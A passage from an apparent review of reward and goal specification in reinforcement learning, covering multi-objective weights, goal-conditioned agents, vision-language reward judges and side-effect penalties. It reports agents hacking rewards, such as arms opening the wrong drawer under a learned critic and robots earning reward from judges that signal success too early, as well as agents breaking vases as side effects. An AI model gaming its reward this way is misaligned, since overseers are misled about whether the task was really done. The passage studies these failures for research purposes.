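| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

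Pitis proves that no formula with fixed weights can solve this problem in general. Besides some technical conditions, he requires that the combined preferences meet the expected-utility conditions, that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match the ones it will have tomorrow, and that the agent be indifferent between two options that are equally good under every objective. When the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov reward on the original states meets all three requirements.

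The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. It stores only one extra number per objective, and if the state includes those numbers, a single Markov reward works again. The theorem is a good argument for changing the weights, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis.

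Under this remedy, the first day's preferences determine the plan permanently. Pitis objects that later generations should not have to carry out the wishes of earlier ones, and suggests blending the inherited weights with current ones at every step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If the inherited weights make up 90% of the blend, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This schedule is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, slightly below the maximum of 3.20.

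### More components to specify

Someone still has to specify each objective, however the weights change. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEMUR* that multi-objective methods usually assume a well-specified reward for every objective, so designers face the old problem of reward design once for each objective. The energy objective in Liu and colleagues' game, for example, counts every unit spent as a loss. An agent that gives this objective all the weight tends to collect the batteries and then ask for help, because that ends the game and stops the losses. It survives for 11.98 steps on average, fewer than an agent with equal weights.

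Defenders of vector rewards can reply that a scalar reward for the same task contains the same terms, already added together. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has a single value function, an engineer can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, she might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. She can then check whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight. Vamplew and colleagues also claim that separate objectives are typically easier to specify than one reward that covers everything, though they argue for this without testing it experimentally.

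Changeable weights can nevertheless make a faulty objective more harmful. With fixed weights, a designer only has to check the agent's behaviour at one setting. If users can choose any weights, every objective has to produce acceptable behaviour even when it has all the weight, because a fault that makes no difference at a weight of 10% may determine everything the agent does at 100%.

Adikari and colleagues try to avoid writing the objectives by hand. Several teachers compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a separate network for each teacher learns a reward that explains that teacher's choices. This keeps an expert's judgement of how firmly a robot grips an object separate from a layperson's judgement of whether it put the object in the right place. The agent then learns a set of policies that weight the teachers' rewards differently. In simulated movement and manipulation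 tasks, the method came closer than rival methods to the results of an agent with access to the true rewards. But it assumes that each teacher judges by a weighted sum of hidden rewards, which guarantees that there is a correct answer to recover. Real people may not judge this way.

Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to make mistakes and want people to review deployed agents regularly. If the priorities turn out to be wrong, the reviewers can select another policy without retraining. If the agent has misjudged its returns on some objective, it needs more training. If an objective is missing, the designers have to change the system itself. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller that has one objective for pollution across part of a city, and its policies turn out to cause high pollution around a school. The designers then have to add a separate objective for places like schools,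 because raising the weight on total pollution would not give the school priority over any other street.

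## The case that the design work moves from the reward to the goal

Giving schools their own objective is a design decision, much like adding a term to a reward function. Sceptics argue that goals mostly move this work elsewhere. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even though they build goal-conditioned agents themselves. In their view, having to specify a function that rewards reaching each goal limits the standard method for the same reasons that reward engineering does.

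Depending on the kind of goal, a designer has to choose:

- what to measure
- the goal space
- the achievement test
- the goal weights
- the switching rule

### Measurements and goal spaces

Goal weights can refer only to quantities that the designer chose to measure. An operator can tell the Doom agent to value health, but not to explore more of the maze, because nobody measured exploration. Leaving out a measurement can also hurt the agent's performance on a task the designer did measure, as with the Doom agent that predicted only frags.

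With target states, the designer chooses which parts of the state make up a goal. Choi and colleagues tested a bad choice with a simulated point that has to move to a given position while random forces push it about in some dimensions. The usual reward counts distance equally in every dimension, so the agent spends effort on dimensions it can barely control. They let the agent learn a scale for each dimension instead. In a two-dimensional version, the penalty for being at (x, y) when the goal is (gₓ, gᵧ) became

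|x − gₓ| / 0.368 + |y − gᵧ| / 1.648

The wind affects only y, so the penalty for an error in x is now about 4.5 times the penalty for the same error in y. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent with learned scales reached its target in the calm dimension sooner than the standard agent. But the scales reflect what the agent can control, which may differ from what its user wants. For example, if the windy direction leads to a cliff, errors in that direction matter most, but the learned penalty gives them the least weight.

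### When a goal counts as reached

A goal usually counts as reached when the straight-line distance to it is below a threshold ε, so a robot on the wrong side of a thin wall can pass the test. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a network to estimate distance in steps, defined as the average of the number of steps from one state to another and the number back. By this measure, the robot behind the wall is far from its goal.

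But the threshold becomes harder to set. If the network learns from the agent's own attempts, its distances change as the agent's behaviour changes, and the region within ε of the goal can expand during training. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues suggest measuring distance by the number of steps a randomly moving agent would take, since random behaviour stays the same. A designer still has to choose ε, but as a number of random-walk steps.

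### What the Doom agents did under other weights

Weights seem the easiest choice to get right, because a user who wants kills can ask for kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this with the three agents from their experiment on training goals. The table compares goals that put all the weight on one measurement with the mixed goal, which puts 0.5 on ammunition, 0.5 on health and 1 on frags (kills).

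| Weights during training | Frags, mixed goal | Frags, frags-only goal | Final health, mixed goal | Final health, health-only goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mixed goal | 33.6 | 11.5 | 97.0 | 2.7 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 96.9 | 77.8 |
| Random, −1 to 1 | 28.9 | 24.6 | 94.3 | 69.6 |

Every agent killed fewer monsters when its goal was only to kill monsters, and ended with less health when its goal was only health. When killing monsters was its only goal, the agent trained on the mixed goal finished with 0.3 rounds of ammunition and an average health of −3.7, so it usually died.

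The 66% drop in frags for the agent trained on a single goal is partly due to its unfamiliarity with any other goal, rather than the quality of the weights. The agents trained on random weights had practised with many goals, and their frags fell by 35% and 15%. The 15% is probably closest to the effect of the weights alone, because that agent had practised on the widest range. Training an agent to predict all three measurements but pursue only frags would have isolated this effect better.

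The remaining drop probably occurs because the agent predicts only 3.66 seconds ahead in an episode that can last a minute. Ammunition it picks up now may produce kills only after the forecast ends, so a frags-only goal gives it little reason to pick any up.

The weights on ammunition and health make up for this, in the same way as a shaped reward. Define a potential for each state,

Φ = 0.5 × ammunition / 7.5 + 0.5 × health / 30

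Over any forecast interval, the mixed goal then gives a score of

frags gained + Φ(later) − Φ(now)

Apart from discounting, the last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. Ng's guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the agent to maximise the whole return and this agent looks only 32 steps ahead. The potential left at the end of the forecast therefore affects its choices, serving as a rough estimate of how many more monsters the agent can kill with its remaining ammunition and health.

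The better weights are therefore a shaped reward if the designer wants only kills, but they describe the actual goal if the designer also wants the agent to survive with ammunition to spare. The goal vector is the same in both cases. Unlike with ordinary shaping, the user can try other weights without retraining the agent, though this is still trial and error. The divisors 7.5 and 30 are also a design choice. They are the standard deviations of ammunition and health when an agent explores at random, so they depend on how a random player fares on that map.

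### Evolving the goals in Oslo

In 2019, Kai Olav Ellefsen and Jim Torresen of the University of Oslo tried to automate the choice of weights and the switching rule. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, they left the predictions of the Doom agent trained on random weights between −1 and 1 unchanged and added a small network that sets the three goal weights from the current ammunition, health and frags. An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 such networks and, over 100 generations, repeatedly kept the best and altered them at random.

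They compared the evolved network with the fixed mixed goal, which they describe as killing monsters with supplies as a useful side-goal. They also compared it with a hand-written rule that used the mixed goal but switched to (0, 1, −1) whenever health fell below 50%, so that an injured agent would avoid fighting and look for health.

In the original Battle scenario, where the score was the number of kills in a minute, the three did not differ significantly. The agent killed monsters so quickly that it took little damage, and its objectives rarely conflicted.

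Ellefsen and Torresen then tested a harder scenario, in which monsters had twice as much health and the agent started with 10% health and no ammunition and lost 100 points for dying. With the fixed goal, the agent was too aggressive and often died. The hand-written rule did better, and the evolved network did significantly better than both. Varying the network's inputs showed that the hand-written rule was based on the wrong quantity, because the network's weights responded to ammunition and not to health. With little ammunition, the agent concentrated on collecting more, and once it had some, it attacked.

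In a third scenario, Ellefsen and Torresen also removed all ammunition from the map. They added a defensive fixed goal, (1, 1, −1), which they expected to be optimal, but the evolved network beat it too. This time the network's weights depended on health. The agent's goal was to seek only health when health was critically low, and otherwise to seek ammunition too, although there was none. Ellefsen and Torresen suspect that this kept the agent moving towards objects that looked a little like ammunition and so away from danger. If so, the weight on ammunition stood in for a weight on movement, which was not measured.

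The study shows that good goals depend on the situation and that a search can find them. It is weaker evidence that the weights need to change during a game, because the fixed goals in the comparison were written by hand. A search for the best fixed weights in each scenario might have narrowed the gap. The search may also have used more episodes than the paper suggests. The paper counts 5,000 one-minute episodes, against about 95,000 for training the original agent, but it also says that each evaluation was an average over eight tests. If each test was an episode, the search used 40,000 episodes.

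The sceptic's strongest evidence is the score used to select the networks, kills minus 100 for a death, which is a hand-written reward function. The agent had averaged 28.9 kills in the original scenario, so one death cancelled the kills from more than three average games, and the evolved strategies accordingly moved towards health and away from attacking. A penalty of 10 might have favoured different goals. In 2026, Liu, Tan and colleagues trained a second network to set the weights, and that network also had its own reward, for survival.

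### Languages for writing goals

Another approach lets users write goals in near-English, which a compiler turns into a reward. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe a language that Microsoft built into its Bonsai platform for industrial control. It has five commands: reach a range of values, drive a quantity into a range and keep it there, avoid a range, minimise and maximise. To balance a ball on a plate, a user writes a "drive" goal to bring the ball to the centre and an "avoid" goal to stop it falling off.

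The program translates these goals into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen eventually or always, and then into a dense reward. For a "minimise" goal with an upper limit of c, for example, the reward is based on c − x, where x is the quantity being minimised, so it keeps rising as x falls further below the limit. In a simulated chemical reactor, the agent had to bring the concentration to within 0.25 of its target, and continued training reduced the gap to 0.08.

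The compiler contains the familiar parts of reward design. Zhao and Campos divide each quantity by its estimated range, make the reward twice as steep inside the target region and limit it to between −2 and 2 per step. Without the limit, an agent might end an episode early to escape large penalties. They also add a final reward for episodes that stop early. If the ball falls off at step 40 of 100, the agent receives −2 × 60 = −120, the worst total it could have received by continuing, so it can't gain by dropping the ball.

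This saves users work because the compiler's developers work out such corrections once for many tasks, though users still have to set the ranges. In experiments on five applications, from balancing a ball to factory logistics, agents learned to satisfy their goals, but the experiments did not compare the method with hand-written rewards.

### Success classifiers and vision-language judges

In a simulator, a program can read how far a drawer is open. A real robot usually has only camera images, so its designers often train a network to recognise success. *PAKT* (2026) gave the robot a reward of 1 when a classifier's output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Success looked different in each of the four assembly tasks, which included inserting a peg and fitting a memory module, so each task needed its own classifier, trained on its own set of examples.

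A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge many tasks from a written instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used one as the only source of reward for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The model often signalled success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object. During training, the agent collected more and more reward but never completed the task. A yes-or-no test is therefore also open to reward hacking.

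Designers can reduce false positives by asking for more certainty. *VLAW* (2026) found a direct yes-or-no answer too optimistic and counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. Gumbsch and colleagues note that careful wording also helps, but that writing detailed instructions by hand brings back the old problem of specifying a reward. They had a second model rewrite the instruction, using three to ten demonstrations in which a person had labelled success. The search maximises

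share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

The 0.01 is another exchange rate, here between accepting successes and rejecting failures. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00. One that makes it accept every success and wrongly accept 2% of failures scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, so the useless instruction scores higher. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search got stuck on such instructions and rarely recovered, so they ran it several times from different starting points. The chosen instructions led to better policies than the other vision-language rewards they tested.

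More capable models have not removed the problem. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In most failures, estimated progress was high but the robot had little real success. With SOLE-R1, a smaller model the researchers trained to estimate progress, robots reached 50% on 24 tasks.

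Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and classified the failures. The judge had reported a success that hadn't happened in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. These percentages cover only failures, so they don't measure how often each judge is wrong overall. Both general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. SOLE-R1 more often made the opposite mistake. In 34% of its failures, it missed a brief event, such as the gripper touching an object, and the robot got too little reward to learn from.

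SOLE-R1 also has a shaped reward in its training data. For simulated videos, the researchers computed progress from the distance between gripper and object and the distance between object and target, and tuned the balance between the two for each task. The model works on tasks that were not in its training data, so its users don't have to do that tuning. But the designers' choices about how to score partial progress influence every robot that learns from the model.

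### The wrong drawer

Such judges can look very accurate on fixed recordings. *TOPReward* (2026) tested several on 279 robot attempts, 150 of them successful. It measured each judge's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, while the best judge reached 0.965 and Robometer-4B, a model trained to score robot videos, reached 0.930.

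*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. The team instructed a simulated arm to open the middle drawer and trained it further on Robometer's scores. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer by mistake also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. A designer watching only the success rate would have thought the training had worked.

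Robometer's AUC on the arm's initial attempts was 0.850, but only 0.539 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. Such failures made up about 17% of all failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The 0.914, calculated here from the other figures, applies to ordinary failures, in which the arm mostly accomplished little. These failures are easy to recognise, and there are so many of them that they hide the other kind.

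Luo and colleagues use a standard result to predict what training will do. If training only slightly changes the initial policy, then for each kind of outcome

growth rate of its log probability = its average score − the average score of all attempts

Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. Subtracting the overall average gives nearly equal growth rates of 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even though successes score slightly higher, because both replace attempts that score much lower.

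Adding an explicit success test doesn't solve this. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, that test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. Training with the published method again increased both wrong-drawer failures and real successes. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials, after training on Robometer in simulation.

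### Why a test may still be easier to get right

The same experiments also provide good evidence for defenders of goals. When Luo and colleagues trained the arm on the simulator's own signal of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The success criterion has one main number, an opening of at least 54 mm. It leaves much less to tune than the brick-stacking reward, which has five weighted terms, and it gives no credit for partial progress that an agent could collect indefinitely.

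Errors in a test are also easier to recognise than errors in a reward. A person watching a video can tell whether the robot opened the right drawer, but not whether a shaped reward of 7.3 was correct. Zhao and Campos similarly argue for their language that a reward figure means little to someone who doesn't know the typical and best values for that problem, whereas the platform can report how often the agent reached its goal and how far from it the agent ended up.

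Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that designers can run before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label each outcome, score the attempts with the proposed reward and compare the averages. For the drawer, the warning sign is that wrong-drawer attempts score higher on average than all attempts combined. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, against 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In a task with two cubes, it identified which one of three arrangements would lead the robot to learn to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, the error rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

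They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. An opened upper drawer then appears closed, so opening it earns no reward. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by an insignificant 1.9 points. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

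The check works only if someone thinks to include the wrong drawer as a category, and training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The repair needs a simulator in which a program can move objects back. Still, designers of shaped rewards rarely have anything as direct. Even training on the simulator's signal raised the share of attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer by about 5 percentage points, counting attempts in which it also opened the middle one, because the goal did not require leaving the other drawers alone.

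## What a stated goal leaves out: side effects and safety

When the arm opened the upper drawer along with the middle one, it caused a side effect, a change to the environment that the stated goal neither requires nor rules out. A well-chosen goal prevents some harm, but even with the goal of reaching the finish line, OpenAI's boat could still have rammed other boats on the way.

### A box, a vase and a target state

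In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every accident. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They think the designer wants something like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

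The same argument applies to an agent whose goal is a position for the box. Suppose the box takes 10 steps to reach that position through the vase and 12 steps around it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival is discounted to 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 on the short route and 0.99¹² = 0.886 on the long one. The agent therefore breaks the vase for a gain of 2%. It would pass the achievement test on either route, because the test checks only the box. An agent with goal weights does the same if nobody measures broken vases.

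A designer could instead use a picture of the whole room as the goal, with the box moved and the vase intact. This would protect the vase, but it would also give the agent a reason to put back a chair that somebody had moved. Amodei and colleagues see the same problem in penalising every difference from the initial state, which would make an agent resist natural changes and other people's actions. The picture also shows only the final state, so the robot could still bump into someone on the way.

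*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can push it back. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward in such tests but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm had a way to avoid side effects.

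### The toy train

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, simulated a household robot told to go to a purple door. A robot that followed only this instruction walked over a vase. In another room, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, which the robot can fetch. The robot reached the door and kept the train running when the specified reward covered both, but it let the train run out of power when the reward covered only the door.

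Here the harm comes from something the robot fails to do, so a penalty for disturbing the room does not help. Shah and colleagues tried penalising any difference from the starting state. They also tried relative reachability, which penalises making other states harder to reach. Putting in a battery counted as a side effect under both penalties, so the robot did not do it and the train stopped. In a version where the robot only had to leave a moving train alone, the penalty on differences made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place.

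Shah and colleagues' method infers what people want from the state of the room when the robot arrives. An intact vase in a busy spot suggests that people have been walking around it. A running train and one missing battery suggest that someone wants the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery without being told to. But it broke a vase far from the person's usual route, because a vase there could have stayed intact without anyone taking care to avoid it. The method also needs a full model of the environment, and the designer must list the relevant features in advance, including the number of broken vases.

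### Contrastive agents that arrive and then fall

Some accidents also interfere with the goal. A robot that has fallen over cannot stay at its target, so an agent that maximises its discounted time there should need no extra instruction to avoid falling. Yet contrastive agents often reached the goal and then fell or collided, and *Arrive and Survive*, by Li and colleagues, explains why.

If a robot falls after ten steps, the program draws its positive goals from those ten states, and it draws just as many as from an attempt that lasted 500. The network therefore does not learn how much future an action left. Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the survival mass:

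Z(s, a) = (1 − γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …)

Here Sₖ is the probability that the agent has not failed k steps after taking action a in state s. For a single recorded attempt with L states between the action and the failure, the sum is 1 − γᴸ.

Suppose a robot can lunge at its goal and fall after 10 steps, or walk there and stay upright for 500. Either way, it spends half of its discounted future at the goal, so the standard method gives both actions a value of 0.5. But with γ = 0.99, the survival mass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096 for lunging and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993 for walking. The true values are 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048 and 0.5 × 0.993 = 0.497, so walking is about ten times better. Early in training, when most attempts end in a fall, this error can keep the agent repeating those attempts.

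Li and colleagues make two corrections. They multiply each training example's loss by the 1 − γᴸ of its attempt, so a 10-step attempt counts about a tenth as much as a 500-step one. They also train a small extra network to estimate Z, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high value of

contrastive score + log Z(s, a)

Since the contrastive score is a logarithm, adding log Z to it multiplies the probability by Z. In the example, this lowers the score for lunging by 2.35 and the score for walking by 0.01. To make each yes-or-no training example for the extra network, the program draws a random number of steps and checks whether the robot was still going after that many.

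Li and colleagues tested the corrected method, Safe-CRL, on twelve simulated tasks. In two, a simple robot or a car drives among obstacles, pitfalls and moving hazards, and receives a new goal each time it reaches one. In the other ten, the ant or the humanoid heads for a fixed target in the open, in a maze or among pitfalls. An episode ends when the agent falls or enters a forbidden area, or after 1,000 steps. To make falls more likely, they made the floor slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints. The table shows results for seven of the tasks before and after the correction, averaged over five training runs.

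| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot among hazards | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| Ant, open floor | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87.2 → 81.0 |
| Ant, H-shaped maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58.3 → 54.0 |
| Ant, big maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62.4 → 51.8 |
| Humanoid, open floor | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 60.9 → 78.5 |
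| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 5.6 → 31.9 |
| Humanoid, big pitfall course | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 30.8 → 66.7 |

With the correction, average survival and time at the goal rose in all twelve tasks, though time at the goal hardly changed in three. The share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all of them with the ant. Li and colleagues point out that the ant still spent more time at the goal in those five. Time at the goal is the right measure for a robot that has to stay at its target, but a delivery robot that only needs to arrive once would have done better in the big maze without the correction.

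Most of the improvement comes from adding log Z. In a smaller test with the humanoid on open floor, log Z alone raised the time at the goal from 14 steps to 289, reweighting the examples alone raised it to 28, and doing both raised it to 297. The correction added less than 3% to the training time. With the correction, the car survived 18.3% longer than with the standard method when new goals kept appearing, but only 2.2% longer with one fixed goal.

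These are large gains from a small change, but the agents are still far from safe. Even with the correction, the humanoid lasted an average of 386 out of 1,000 steps on open floor. The method also needs a failure signal, which someone has to define. Li and colleagues counted falls and entry into forbidden areas as failures, but not contact with maze walls, although one of their examples of bad behaviour is an ant that overshoots its goal and runs into a wall.

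Safe-CRL would not protect the vase either, because a robot can break a vase without ending the episode. The designer could make a broken vase end the episode, but would have to anticipate that the robot might break one, and the method would then treat a broken vase as seriously as a collision with a person. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly handle harm after which the episode continues.

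### Penalising lost options

Researchers have also looked for penalties that cover harm nobody has listed. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the agent the following reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures the damage, and β sets how much it matters. For relative reachability,

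d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, decreases with the time the agent needs to reach x from s, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. A simpler version ignores the time and assigns 1 to every state the agent can reach.

Ignoring everything else in the room, three vases have eight combinations of intact and broken, and an agent that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. In the simpler version, breaking one vase leaves four within reach, a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, a penalty of 7/8 = 0.875. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability penalizes each further break, but by less each time, adding 0.25 for the second vase and 0.125 for the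 third.

The penalty also applies to necessary damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. The designer has to make β large enough to protect the vase but small enough to allow the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each test environment and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, but a designer who had that measure in practice could train the agent on it directly.

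Choosing the baseline is just as difficult. In one of their environments, a sushi restaurant, a customer is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which is irreversible. When the baseline was doing nothing for the whole episode, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt sometimes put it back, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a step leads to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway.

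More recent methods need similar choices. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could do on a list of other reward functions. The designer must choose the list, the baseline action and the weight of the penalty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate from the outcome, and this rate also depends on a reference action.

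Relative reachability also requires a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of states. An environment with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact method is impractical beyond gridworlds.

### Keeping future tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task is to reach some state. In an environment without chance, a task contributes

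γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need from its current state, and n′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. A broken vase makes n infinite for every task that requires an intact one, so those tasks contribute nothing. The agent also gains nothing by saving the sushi, because n′ is infinite for any task that needs a dish the customer would have eaten.

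Krakovna and colleagues tested both an exact calculation and a goal-conditioned network, which learns to estimate how quickly the agent can reach each state. The table shows averages per episode: the sushi column shows how many times the agent interfered with the dish, and the other columns show the number of side effects. The last two environments are puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins.

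| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

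The exact version with a baseline worked wherever it could run. The network could also run on the largest puzzle, but it left about a third of the side effects there. These results support the idea, but the environments are tiny, and a robot in a real kitchen would depend on the network, which is less reliable.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed the baseline back to doing nothing from the start of the episode. They give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A step-by-step baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. A baseline of doing nothing from the start does give it a reason, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never opened the door. Yet in the 2018 experiments, this baseline had led an agent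 to return a rescued vase to the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent, but people only want it to close the door.

It also matters whose options the agent preserves. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task and attainable-utility methods protect the agent's own options. An agent that locked a door and kept the key would lose none of its options, but other people could no longer get through.

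### Explicit constraints

According to Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but they are too inflexible to use in general. For example, a rule that the starting state must remain reachable would forbid making an omelette, even if the user wanted one, because broken eggs can't be restored. Writing a separate rule for each hazard avoids this problem, but Leike and colleagues consider that approach laborious and brittle.

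*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) shortens the list by naming the variables a robot's skill may change and penalizing changes to all the others. The designer still has to decide which variables describe the environment and how heavily to weight the penalty. The paper uses a weight of 10 with two learning algorithms and 2 with a third. Because the penalty measures change from the starting state, it could also encourage the agent to undo changes made by people.

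Penalties can also make an agent useless. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty without a reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid the penalty without doing the task. It recommends rewarding the outcome, penalising unwanted steps and giving credit for the correct alternative.

The designer also has to decide whether the task or the constraint comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* puts avoiding harm first and lets the agent pursue its objective within that limit. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of performance.

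### Goals stated as acceptable ranges

The robot with the box breaks the vase because two saved steps give it a slightly higher return. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, remove the need to maximise. The user specifies a range of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set. Buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each becomes

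o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the total cost in euros. The agent gains nothing by getting the fruit even more cheaply.

At each step, the algorithm works out which expected totals each action can still lead to, then chooses actions with probabilities that keep the overall average in range. Suppose a shopper needs ten apples, and one shop yields 8 on average and another 14. Choosing the first shop two-thirds of the time gives an average of 8 × 2/3 + 14 × 1/3 = 10. The algorithm guarantees only this average, so on any single trip the shopper may come home with too few or too many apples. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce this variation.

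A range usually leaves several acceptable ways to act, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. It could stay close to what people normally do, or avoid states where a malfunction could have very unpredictable results. Dima and colleagues also think random choice helps, because a random action is unlikely to be especially harmful. But if both routes past the vase are acceptable, an agent that chooses at random will sometimes break it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to quantilizers, which choose at random among the highest-ranked actions.

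The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no state ever recurs, which excludes a robot that can return to its starting point unless the state also includes the time. Dima and colleagues report promising early results for learning without such a model, but only with a single measured quantity. Their numerical experiments test how quickly the algorithm prepares a plan and do not measure side effects. A user can also set limits on the probabilities of events, for example at least 95% for delivering the box and at most 1% for breaking the vase. These limits would rule out choosing a route at random, but the user has to know about the vase to set a limit on breaking it.

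## How reliably trained agents reach the goals they are given

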